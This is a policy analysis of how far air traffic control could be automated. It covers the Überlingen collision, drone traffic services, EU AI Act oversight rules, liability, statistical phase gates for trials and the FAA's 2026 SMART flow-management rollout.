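Software already makes one of the most urgent decisions in aviation, how to avoid an imminent collision, without input from a controller. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), also covered in the National Research Council's 1998 book, exchanges signals with other aircraft's transponders. If a collision seems likely, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that they are in opposite directions. Pilots normally carry out the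 instruction, though on some Airbus models the autopilot can do so.

A controller could not replace this function, because noticing the danger, choosing a manoeuvre, saying it and waiting for the pilot to act would take most or all of the available time. This is the best argument against a general rule that people must make every risky decision, but the system's history also shows how automation and people can work against each other.

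On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was working two positions while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

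Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller's instruction alone, or the TCAS instructions alone, would probably have prevented the collision.

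German investigators found that the international rules for this situation were incomplete and partly contradictory. In November 2003 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, made clear that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until they report that the conflict is over. The controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others while it follows the instruction.

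TCAS does well on the five questions largely because its job is small. Controllers have usually already separated the traffic, so a broken unit rarely causes danger by itself. Its operating limits are clear, since it can only react to aircraft with working transponders and gives no manoeuvre instructions very close to the ground. The rules also specify who must obey whom. An automated controller, by contrast, would have to make correct decisions all day, and TCAS would be one of the layers protecting against its mistakes. The success of TCAS therefore supports full autonomy for brief, last-resort functions, but provides little evidence about tactical control.

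Überlingen also shows that whenever people and software can both give instructions to the same aircraft, pilots need to know which one to obey, and the other needs to stop giving instructions. A provider should test this with late and contradictory messages before it delegates any flights.

### Drones separated by software

Drone traffic services come closer to full autonomy, because software separates whole flights from each other. In the European version, called U-space, an operator sends a planned flight to an approved service provider before take-off. The provider's software approves the flight only if the drone would not be in the same place at the same time as one already authorised. In the United States, the FAA allowed the delivery companies Zipline and Wing in July 2024 to share airspace near Dallas without people watching the sky, with software coordinating their planned flights.

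No controller has to approve each pair of flights. However, the software does most of this separation before take-off, when it can refuse or delay a flight. A drone that loses the service can often return, hover or land in a safe place. It carries no passengers, though it can still injure people below or hit a crewed aircraft.

Regulators have also limited the conditions the software must handle, instead of expecting it to cope with everything. In uncontrolled U-space airspace, crewed aircraft must make their position known electronically. In controlled airspace, controllers can close part of the U-space area to keep drones away from crewed traffic.

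Some of this could work for airliners, such as equipment checks before entry and flight plans that keep aircraft apart for much of the flight. But wind, climb rates and late departures change airliners' paths, so a person or an automated system would still have to adjust those paths in the air. Drone services are good evidence that separation without controllers can work where a flight can wait or land quickly, but not that airliners in a busy sector would stay safe after a failure.

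### Skipping the supervised stage

Some engineers argue that supervised automation is the worst stage. The software does nearly all the work, so the controller's attention drifts and skills fade, yet the controller must still act within seconds when something goes wrong. They conclude that a programme should go straight from good advisory software to software that needs no human backup.

The best-known precedent is Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, which let employees try a car that they were supposed to supervise. It found employees using their phones, and one asleep. The project gave up on cars that needed supervision and worked on cars that needed no driver.

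A supervisor can make a system less safe. Suppose the software creates 10 dangerous situations per million flight hours. If the supervisor resolves 4 of them but causes 5 new ones by overriding good decisions, the total rises to 11. If the supervisor resolves 8 and causes 1, it falls to 3. To judge whether supervision improves safety, a provider therefore needs to count both the dangerous situations that supervisors resolve and the ones they cause.

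However, removing the person improves safety in this example only when mistaken overrides outnumber rescues. It does not reduce the software's own 10 dangerous situations. Anyone who wants to skip the stage must also show that they have a better replacement for the supervisor, such as an independent system that checks each clearance.

Waymo kept trained safety drivers in its cars for years during development and learned from their interventions. Air traffic control could do the same, with limited traffic, short shifts and supervisors who practise takeovers. It should treat this supervised stage as a test, not a permanent arrangement. If the software then fails any of the five questions, the programme should return to advisory systems or limit traffic to what the fallback can handle.

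### Where the main institutions stand

The US Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, is using AI for planning through its SMART programme, while controllers continue to separate aircraft. The department could limit SMART to planning without deciding whether software could ever separate aircraft, so the limit is weak evidence for a permanent ban.

The European Master Plan goes much further. It aims for level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045, but not for full autonomy.

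IFATCA, the controllers' federation, opposes automating step by step through a series of levels, mainly for reasons other than failure rates. Better test results alone are therefore unlikely to change its position, but a design that kept controllers practised and in charge of the context might.

Bluebird's researchers treat full autonomy more as a question to test. Their agents have not yet passed the trainees' exam, and the live trial they describe would leave every clearance to a controller. Their work is compatible with full autonomy as a distant possibility, but they have not claimed their agents are ready for it.

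All of these positions leave a person responsible for separation in the near term. They differ over how far automation should eventually go, but a programme can postpone that question if it has a stopping point for each function.

### Human oversight in European law

European law makes an automated air traffic control system hard to approve without effective human oversight, though it does not ban such systems outright. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

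The requirement to stop safely is awkward for air traffic control because aircraft keep flying, at perhaps 8 miles a minute, after someone presses a stop button. A safe stop requires another system or a team to take over separation, so a provider that cannot cope with a software failure would also struggle to meet this requirement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies only a few of the Act's articles directly to high-risk AI in products covered by a list of other EU laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that civil aviation is in this group and that the EU relies on aviation law to bring in the AI requirements. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the main aviation regulation. The amendment extends the duty to cover the high-risk requirements across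 that regulation's rule-making powers, but leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The details therefore depend on EASA. Its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), but not the advanced automation of Level 3. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

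A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the rules on air traffic services, controllers' licences, ground equipment and U-space among those to be amended. They base the work on the 2024 concept paper about Levels 1 and 2, so the second proposal may not provide a route to Level 3 either.

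EASA's other follow-up, the draft third issue of its concept paper, does cover Level 3 and describes operations in which the person may be remote or absent. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026. The paper is guidance about possible future rules, not law. An unofficial guide to it, mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system imitates a watchful person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

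Delegated oversight will probably be the harder of the two to defend, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons" and a second program is not one. A possible answer is that people would set the second program's limits, watch the operation as a whole and be able to shut it down. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether this counts as effective oversight.

Such an arrangement would still count as full autonomy, as long as safe separation never depended on those people. EASA's top category, 3B, is stricter because nobody takes part in the operation. A provider that wants full autonomy in Europe would therefore have an easier legal case if it kept a person with the power to intervene.

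These rules apply only to AI. According to the unofficial guide, EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI, which draws its own inferences, from ordinary programs in which people wrote every rule. A program like Bluebird's Hawk might count as ordinary. It would still need approval under the normal rules for air traffic software, and its mistakes would be just as dangerous. Britain is outside the EU and EASA, so NATS would need its own regulator's approval for such a system.

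### Who answers for a clearance

A human controller holds a licence, works for a certified provider and can explain a decision to investigators. Software can keep a record, but it cannot hold a licence or pay damages. EASA's questions for regulators include who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The agency also warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough by itself.

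Responsibility could fall on several organisations. Under the Chicago Convention, each state undertakes, as far as it finds practicable, to provide air navigation services in its territory. It can appoint a provider, which buys software from a supplier. If the software turns two aircraft towards each other, the fault may lie in the supplier's code, the provider's settings, a neighbouring centre's data or the regulator's approval.

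The court cases after Überlingen show how confusing legal responsibility can become even without an automated controller. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable to the Tupolev's operator because the state had not validly transferred control of the airspace to the Swiss company Skyguide. Germany appealed, and the parties later settled. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide over how the company had run the control centre that night.

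A provider should not settle who is responsible for an accident by naming a supervisor who could not have prevented it. If the software sends a clearance and an accident follows 20 seconds later, a supervisor who needed a minute to understand the traffic had no real control. Blaming that person would give the supplier and the provider less reason to fix the design.

Legislators could instead make the provider liable for every clearance its software issues, whether or not anyone can prove negligence, and let the provider recover money from a supplier that caused the fault. The provider would need insurance, and investigators would need the software version, its inputs and its decision records. A state can settle liability without any advance in technology, but until it does, even a technically excellent system should not run alone.

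### Three places to apply the questions

The same software could get different answers in different airspace. The table assumes traffic and equipment typical of a large European provider.

| Question | Quiet upper sector at night | Busy terminal area | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider enforce the envelope? | Mostly, but not against emergencies | Rarely, with light aircraft and helicopters nearby | Only with sensors that detect vehicles, people and debris |
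| Can traffic survive a failure? | Plausibly, with a second system | Not at peak traffic with today's routes | Often if the software goes silent, but not if it gives a wrong clearance |
| Can the backup be independent? | Largely, at a cost | Largely, at a higher cost | Partly, as both systems may need the same sensors |
| Can someone lawfully answer? | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
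| Can the provider show reliability? | Not yet, and evidence builds slowly | Not yet | Not yet for clearances |
| Stopping point for now | Delegated automation, with a controller at the desk | Advice, with software sending approved messages | Automatic stop signals, with people giving clearances |

Quiet night traffic is the most promising setting for delegated automation, which is why Maastricht chose it for ARGOS, but it provides too few flight hours to prove quickly that full autonomy is safe. A sector that averages six aircraft for six hours a night produces about 13,000 flight hours a year. At that rate, showing directly that full autonomy meets the European accident target would take nearly 15,000 years with one sector and about 150 years with 100.

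Removing the controller from that sector would also bring little benefit. It would save at most 2,190 controller hours a year, and the provider would have to pay for a second system. The provider could get most of the other benefits while keeping the controller. Light traffic does not make this controller unnecessary, since the Zurich controller had only a few aircraft on his screens before the Überlingen collision. To reconsider full autonomy, the provider would need a backup that had handled every failure and emergency injected during testing by itself, a settled legal position, and evidence pooled from many sectors.

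In a busy terminal area, the problem is time. Two aircraft 10 miles apart, flying towards each other at 200 knots each, reach the usual minimum separation of about 3 miles in 63 seconds. Many aircraft are following temporary headings that will take them into other traffic unless someone turns them again. If 20 arrivals are waiting for a runway that takes 40 an hour, a backup must work for half an hour to land them and also fit in any aircraft that abandons its landing.

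A redesign could change this answer. Each arrival route could end in a holding pattern at a height reserved for that flight, so that an aircraft that received no new instructions would stay separated from other traffic. The provider would have to give up some of the tight spacing that temporary headings allow, then show in unannounced trials that traffic across the whole area settles into a safe state after a failure. It would also have to keep out unequipped aircraft or track them reliably. This may never be practical at an airport surrounded by airspace open to light aircraft.

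On the runway, full autonomy has to be judged separately for each decision. Pilots may not land without a clearance, so if the software stops issuing them, an approaching aircraft climbs away and tries again. This is usually safe for one aircraft, though repeated go-arounds would quickly fill the terminal area. A wrong clearance is far more dangerous, because an aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers its last nautical mile in 26 seconds, and collision-avoidance systems do not give climb or descend instructions so close to the ground.

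Software can safely have the authority to stop aircraft before it has the authority to clear them to proceed. Several large US airports have runway status lights, which turn red without a controller's approval when a runway is unsafe to enter or to use for take-off. Pilots still need a clearance when the lights are off, so a light that fails to come on removes one layer of protection but doesn't send anyone onto the runway.

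The collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024 is an argument for giving warnings directly to pilots. A coast guard aircraft had been on the runway for about 40 seconds when an airliner landed on it, and five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died. A tower display was designed to warn that the runway was occupied, but the controller did not notice it. Providers should therefore introduce automatic stop signals for pilots first. They could later consider automated clearances at airports where sensors track everything on the runway and an independent system can cancel a wrong clearance in time.

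## Setting the conditions for moving to the next phase

A provider that starts with automatic stop signals and leaves automated clearances for later needs a rule for when to move on, called a phase gate. It should write this rule before the first phase begins, because once a programme has a launch date, a budget and managers who have promised results, people can find a reason to call almost any outcome a success.

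### What a gate has to contain

A usable condition for moving to the next phase states a claim that could turn out to be false, how to measure it, the number of observations needed and the pass mark. It also names who decides and lists the results that would lead to a delay, a narrower scope or a return to the previous phase. "The tool performs well in trials" is too vague to use as a condition because nobody could show that a tool had failed it.

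The gate should also set the length of the trial in advance. If managers check the results every week and stop at the first favourable moment, a poor tool gets many chances to pass by luck. They should be free to end the trial early if the tool is causing harm, but not because it seems to be succeeding.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical London trial in which an oversight board sets the entry and exit criteria, monitors the safety limits and decides whether to continue, modify or halt. According to the scenario, nobody has run such a trial in live airspace, which makes the criteria hard to set. The scenario also leaves open who may halt the trial. A sensible arrangement would let any controller on duty switch the tool off at once, but only the board could switch it back on or approve the next phase. The programme manager would present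 the evidence but not vote.

### Widening the area or raising the authority

A programme can use the same tool in more places or give it more authority where it already works, but evidence for one of these steps is poor evidence for the other.

Suppose an advisory tool has made 23,760 recommendations in a sector where most aircraft fly level, and only 5% of them (1,188) were for descending aircraft. If none of those 1,188 was unsafe, the provider can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 396 recommendations for descending aircraft is unsafe. That is weak evidence for moving the tool to a sector full of arrivals, even though the overall total is large. Before extending the tool's use to the new sector, the provider needs results from similar traffic, as well as trained staff and working data feeds in that sector.

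Before giving the software more authority, the provider needs to know what the software would do if nobody corrected it. If 22 centres each collected 23,760 recommendations, the provider would have more than half a million. But controllers would have blocked the worst ones, so the provider would still have to judge each recommendation as if an aircraft had followed it.

It is also better to make one change at a time. Suppose a provider extends a tool to ten more sectors and lets it send clearances in the same month. If losses of separation then rise, nobody will know which change to reverse. Combining either change with a higher traffic limit or a major software update would cause the same problem.

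### A gate for a conflict-resolution adviser

In a sector with 30 flights and 11 crossing conflicts an hour, an advisory system might recommend one solution to each conflict, and the controller would speak the clearance if they agreed. In the next phase, the software would send the clearance by data link once the controller had approved it, roughly as at level 2 of the European Master Plan. Speaking a clearance gives controllers a last chance to notice a mistake, which they may lose if they only press a button. The conditions for moving to that phase must therefore include a test of whether controllers catch bad recommendations before approving them.

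The claim could read: "In this sector by day, with up to 30 flights an hour, controllers using the adviser will approve fewer than 1 unsafe clearance per 10,000 conflicts." A clearance counts as unsafe if it would lead to a loss of separation if the pilot responds slowly, the aircraft climbs slowly or the wind differs from the forecast. The provider should apply the same definition to its controllers' past solutions to conflicts. If 1 in 5,000 of those was unsafe, the new phase would have to be at least twice as safe to meet the claim.

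The trial runs for 12 hours a day over 180 days, and 50 controllers take part.

| Measure | Sample | Pass mark | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | All 23,760 live recommendations | None, but the board investigates a sharp change | Not applicable |
| Unsafe recommendations | The same 23,760, each replayed afterwards | No more than 6 | Narrower scope if they share a cause, otherwise a hold |
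| Planted errors that controllers catch | 200 in a simulator, four per controller | At least 170 | Hold |
| Conflicts resolved in time without the tool | 1,100 in a simulator before the trial and 1,100 after | A fall of no more than 3 percentage points | Return to the previous phase |

The first two pass marks follow from the claim. With six unsafe recommendations in 23,760, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 2,000. With 30 misses in 200 planted errors, it can be 95% confident that controllers miss fewer than 1 in 5. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for unsafe recommendations that controllers miss. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the provider can be at least 90% confident in the combined limit.

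A strict gate also rejects some good tools. Under the six-event limit, a tool with a true unsafe rate of 1 in 2,000 has only about a 5% chance of passing, but a tool with a rate of 1 in 5,000 has about a 20% chance of failing. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of failing is about 1%. A longer trial would reduce the risk of passing an unsafe tool or failing a good one, and the provider should choose its length with both errors in mind.

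The planted errors need the most care. They should resemble mistakes the software made in shadow mode, because controllers may catch an absurd recommendation and still miss a realistic one. Controllers should respond to them using the same approval button as in the next phase. Even one planted error in a two-hour session with 22 conflicts is far more frequent than real errors should be, so many sessions should contain none. Controllers will probably still be more alert than in ordinary service, so a failure on this measure is more informative than a pass. The provider also learns less from testing one person four times than from testing four people once each, so the limit of 30 misses is somewhat generous.

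The last measure uses the simulator without the adviser. Scores could fall by about 2 points between the two rounds by chance alone, so a pass mark that allowed no fall would fail many sound programmes.

### Why the acceptance rate has no pass mark

Suppose that 96% of an adviser's recommendations are good and 4% are poor. One team of controllers accepts 99.5% of the good ones and 25% of the poor ones. Another team accepts 97% of the good ones and 85% of the poor ones. Both teams accept 96.5% of recommendations overall, but the second accepts more than three times as many poor ones.

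The planted errors distinguish the two teams, since the first would catch about three quarters of them and the second about 15%. Setting a target for the acceptance rate would make matters worse, because controllers could meet it by checking less. Changes in the rate are still useful to track. If it rises from 90% to 98% over six months while the software stays the same, the board should find out why.

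### Four results and four decisions

The next table shows four possible outcomes of the same trial.

| Acceptance | Unsafe recommendations | Planted errors caught | Change without the tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 3 | 181 of 200 | Down 1 point | Proceed |
| 98% | 4 | 128 of 200 | Down 1 point | Hold |
| 88% | 15, of which 13 involved descending aircraft | 178 of 200 | Down 1 point | Narrow the scope |
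| 94% | 2 | 175 of 200 | Down 8 points | Return to the previous phase |

A decision to proceed lets the software send approved clearances only in this sector, during the day, and at the same traffic level.

The software is good, but controllers who catch only 128 planted errors have largely stopped checking it. A manager who saw only the 98% acceptance rate and the four unsafe recommendations would probably move to the next phase. The board should instead keep the tool in its current phase while designers change the display or trainers change the drills, then repeat the test with new planted errors.

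If most of the problems involved descending aircraft, the provider can restrict the tool to level traffic. It should then test the tool on new data before passing it, because almost any tool looks good once its failures are removed from the old data. If level traffic produced 17,000 of the original recommendations, collecting 6,000 new ones would take about nine weeks. If none of those were unsafe, the tool would meet the 1-in-2,000 limit for level traffic.

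An 8-point fall in unaided performance means the tool is weakening the skills the provider needs when the tool fails. Controllers should go back to a probe that flags conflicts but doesn't suggest solutions, at least until their unaided scores recover.

### Holding and going back

Some triggers should take effect during a trial without waiting for a board meeting. The adviser in the example makes 924 recommendations a week. If its true rate of unsafe recommendations were 1 in 5,000, three in the same week would happen by chance about once in 20 years, so three is a good reason to suspend it. An unsafe clearance that reaches an aircraft should also suspend the adviser until investigators can explain how it happened.

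Missing or late data also need a trigger. In the London scenario, a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make recommendations unreliable with no obvious sign to the controller or the software. The proposal there is to monitor the agent's own estimate of how well things will go, since a sudden drop might indicate a problem. Nobody has yet shown that this estimate tracks real safety margins, so for now a drop could justify a closer look, but the data would still need to be checked directly.

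A provider can return to the previous phase only if the earlier way of working still exists. Until the tool has passed its gate, the provider should keep the old displays running, keep controllers trained on them, and avoid cutting staff or promising airlines extra capacity. Otherwise going back would itself cause delays, and the board would be under pressure to rule it out.

### SMART's first fifty days

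The FAA's SMART is a flow-management adviser. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. It combines about 200 streams of data, including schedules, weather and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest better routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool is for traffic managers and is "not about automating air traffic control".

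Several people can stop a recommendation. Specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send suggestions to the national command center in Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned, where managers decide (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Airlines can then decline a new route (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*).

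The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "We slow roll this" and added that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The FAA added its centres in Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October, then extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November without giving the software any new authority. House Democrats counted that date as day 50 of a planned 90-day validation, MeriTalk reported.

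### What can be learned from the FAA's figures

When it announced the November expansion, the FAA said that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. The average saving per flight was 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. That comes to 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. Jordan, in *FAA taps AI to ease air traffic jams for Charlotte's airport*, adds that the flights carried 24,000 passengers, so passengers saved about 4,000 hours in total.

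These early results are useful because they show that the chain from software to command center to facility to airline works, and that people along it accept some of the suggestions. The results cover only 3.6 flights a day over the 50 days, while American Airlines alone expected to operate 7,021 flights on its busiest day in November. But the sample is large enough to estimate the average saving fairly precisely. If savings typically varied by about 10 minutes from flight to flight, chance would shift the average by no more than about a minute and a half.

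The baseline is a bigger problem. According to Jordan, one SMART route from Charlotte to Philadelphia cut more than 30 minutes and 219 nautical miles from the original flight plan. The airports are only about 390 nautical miles apart, so the original plan must have included a very long detour. A dispatcher or controller might have shortened it anyway as the storm moved. If the FAA measured all 180 flights against their filed plans, it credited SMART with savings that would have happened without it, as the early mileage figures did for URET.

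Two reports about flights from Tampa to Dallas show how much a reported time saving can depend on the baseline. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes a cargo flight that arrived 12 minutes early, while Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* mentions a flight that saved 42 minutes. These may be different flights, but a single flight could fit both descriptions if planners had expected it to land 30 minutes late.

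Reports also differ on where the 180 flights were. Pope places them in the Washington area, and The Dallas Morning News across the United States. Delta told Hurt that 29 of its flights accepted SMART routes in Atlanta on 4 November. If the 180 include those, that day in Atlanta accounted for about a sixth of the total. In that case, most of the savings may come from a few stormy days, and Washington, the original test area, may have contributed little.

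Delta also said that Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations that day, or 86%. The eight refusals show that managers were not approving everything, but nobody can tell whether they refused the right ones without knowing which of the 58 were good.

The average could still be roughly correct. The same company's tool for airlines saved Alaska Airlines 5.3 minutes per flight in an earlier trial, according to Popular Science's *The FAA just made East Coast flight routes shorter*. A national agency can see more of the traffic than one airline, and it may have picked flights with more to gain. But the FAA's figures leave out any delay that rerouted flights caused to others, and they don't show that the reroutes were safe. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rate of problems could be as high as 1 in 60.

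### The dispute over the expansion

On 9 October, 25 lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. According to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, they asked whether the FAA had formally decided that the tool was ready for service, completed a signed safety risk document, or shortened any reviews to meet the launch date. They also asked how it had tested the models in severe weather and with degraded data, and whether controllers could override a suggestion after their facility's managers had accepted it. The lawmakers had heard that some safety staff learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

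Four days later, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They wanted to know whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability, MeriTalk reported. They also questioned why it had started in crowded airspace instead of somewhere simpler. There is a case for that choice, since testing a tool for relieving congestion in uncongested airspace would reveal little about how well it works, but crowded airspace makes an early mistake more serious.

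When SMART launched, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the system, and so could not judge its effect on controllers. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) included the statement alongside praise from the airlines' trade association. The union did not call SMART unsafe, but controllers receive the rerouted traffic, so leaving them out removed an obvious source of warnings.

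After the November expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote in a letter of 24 November that they had received no substantive evidence of proper validation. They called the system "largely untested" and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns, according to CNA. If those reports are true, they matter for any decision to move to the next phase, because staff who are afraid to report problems during a trial will report few of them. The letter also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, AVweb reported.

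According to MeriTalk, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that SMART is separate from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart, and that the FAA expanded it because aviation users had asked to test it on routes outside the capital region. When Representative Hank Johnson asked for the benchmarks that showed SMART was ready, Bedford said that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and repeated that SMART was separate from those systems, but he named no benchmarks.

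The first reply is strong but incomplete, because traffic still connects the two systems. A crash in SMART should not blank a controller's screen, and a faulty recommendation cannot reach a pilot as a clearance. But if SMART underestimates a storm and planners send twenty flights through the same gap, a controller still has to separate them when the gap closes. Hurt quotes the FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, as saying that better weather information allows flights where the older system would have ruled them out. Those extra flights are a benefit when the forecast is right, but they are also a reason to count how often it is wrong.

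The second reply shows demand for the tool but doesn't establish that it is ready. Airlines gain when a flight saves fuel, while controllers in the next sector handle any extra work. Users had also been less eager in June, when an FAA adviser said operators were telling the agency "You're going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. They may have changed their minds after using the tool, which would be mildly encouraging.

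Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials have also said phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. But the FAA does not appear to have published pass marks or results for those assessments by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether SMART met set conditions for expansion early or expanded without any.

### Which gates a flow adviser needs

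SMART advises on traffic flow and does not separate aircraft. It therefore has to meet fewer conditions than tactical automation before moving to the next phase, though several of the conditions are the same for both. Much of the criticism treats SMART as if it separated aircraft, while some of its defenders argue as if a tool that doesn't do so needs hardly any testing.

| What to establish | Flow adviser | Tactical automation |
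|---|---|---|
| A benefit over similar flights without the tool | Yes | Yes, once safety is settled |
| Accurate forecasts, including in storms and with missing data | Yes, for traffic and weather hours ahead | Yes, for flight paths minutes ahead |
| No increase in overloaded sectors | Yes | Yes |
| People who catch bad advice | Yes, traffic managers with minutes or hours to decide | Yes, if the design relies on controllers to check |
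| Staff who can work without the tool | Yes, through planned days on the older system | Yes, through unannounced failures at peak traffic |
| A low rate of unsafe clearances | No, because it issues none | Yes |
| A backup that can separate aircraft | No | Yes, wherever traffic exceeds fallback capacity |

The FAA could measure SMART's benefit with a simple trial. For a few months, the software could withhold a random half of its suitable recommendations, and planners would handle those flights as usual. This would not reduce safety, because those flights would get the same service as today. If flight times have a standard deviation of about 20 minutes and SMART saves an average of 5, about 500 flights, split evenly between the two groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Comparing whole days with and without SMART would take longer, but would also show whether rerouted flights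 delay others.

At 3.6 flights a day, reaching 500 would take nearly 140 days, so even the full 90 days might not have been enough. The best argument for expanding early is that a wider trial collects evidence faster. That holds only if the FAA sets up the expansion as a trial, with a comparison group and a pass mark. If it adds 18 centres at once without either, it will have more flights to count but be just as unsure what those flights would have done otherwise.

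To track sector overload, the FAA could record each time traffic exceeds a sector's limit within a few hours of a SMART reroute, and compare the rate with the rate on similar days before SMART's launch. A rise should trigger a hold in the affected regions, but not necessarily nationwide, since a fault in Miami's storm forecasts would be a poor reason to stop using SMART in Seattle.

### The cost of waiting and of moving early

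Waiting can also do harm. At the December hearing, Bedford said that a storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Washington's Reagan National airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find a way round it. *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026) reports his warning that the whole system is under extreme strain. Slow programmes can also deliver little. Representative Troy Nehls told the hearing that the FAA had deployed less than 20% of NextGen, the modernisation programme it launched in 2003, according to *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026). But finishing a 90-day test adds little to a delay that long.

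A rough rule is to wait when:

fall in the chance of a failure × cost of the failure > benefit per day × days of waiting

SMART's expansion would have had to wait 40 days. At the original pace, 144 more flights would have saved 24 hours, worth about €144,000 at the €100 a minute that NATS uses. If national use raised the number of flights twentyfold, the benefit would be about €2.9 million. If a serious planning failure would cost €50 million in delays, waiting would be worthwhile only if the last 40 days of testing cut the chance of such a failure by at least about 6 percentage points. That is a lot for a tool whose advice several people can reject, so the early expansion was probably not reckless. However, publishing the pass marks first would not have delayed it.

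The same rule gives a different answer for tactical automation. Suppose a new phase would save €1 million in staff time over six months, and a mid-air collision would cost €1 billion, not counting the lives lost. Waiting six months is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a collision by just 0.1 percentage points.

Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. At the earlier illustrative rates, a controller alone misses 1 conflict in 100, and a controller with a good probe misses 1 in 2,000. In a sector with 23,760 conflicts over six months, delaying the probe by six months would mean about 226 more missed conflicts. Most would end harmlessly because of short-term alerts, luck or a pilot's action. Even so, a board that counts only the dangers of the new tool will wait too long. The gate should therefore set a deadline for the board's decision, and the board should have to give evidence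 for a hold, just as it would for proceeding.

SMART's planned 90 days end around 20 December 2026, so the FAA can still publish the tool's results against stated benchmarks. It should do so before it gives the tool more authority, for example by letting recommendations go straight to airlines without a local manager's approval. Acceptance by 22 centres would be poor evidence for that step, because managers' refusals have helped keep the tool's bad recommendations from taking effect.
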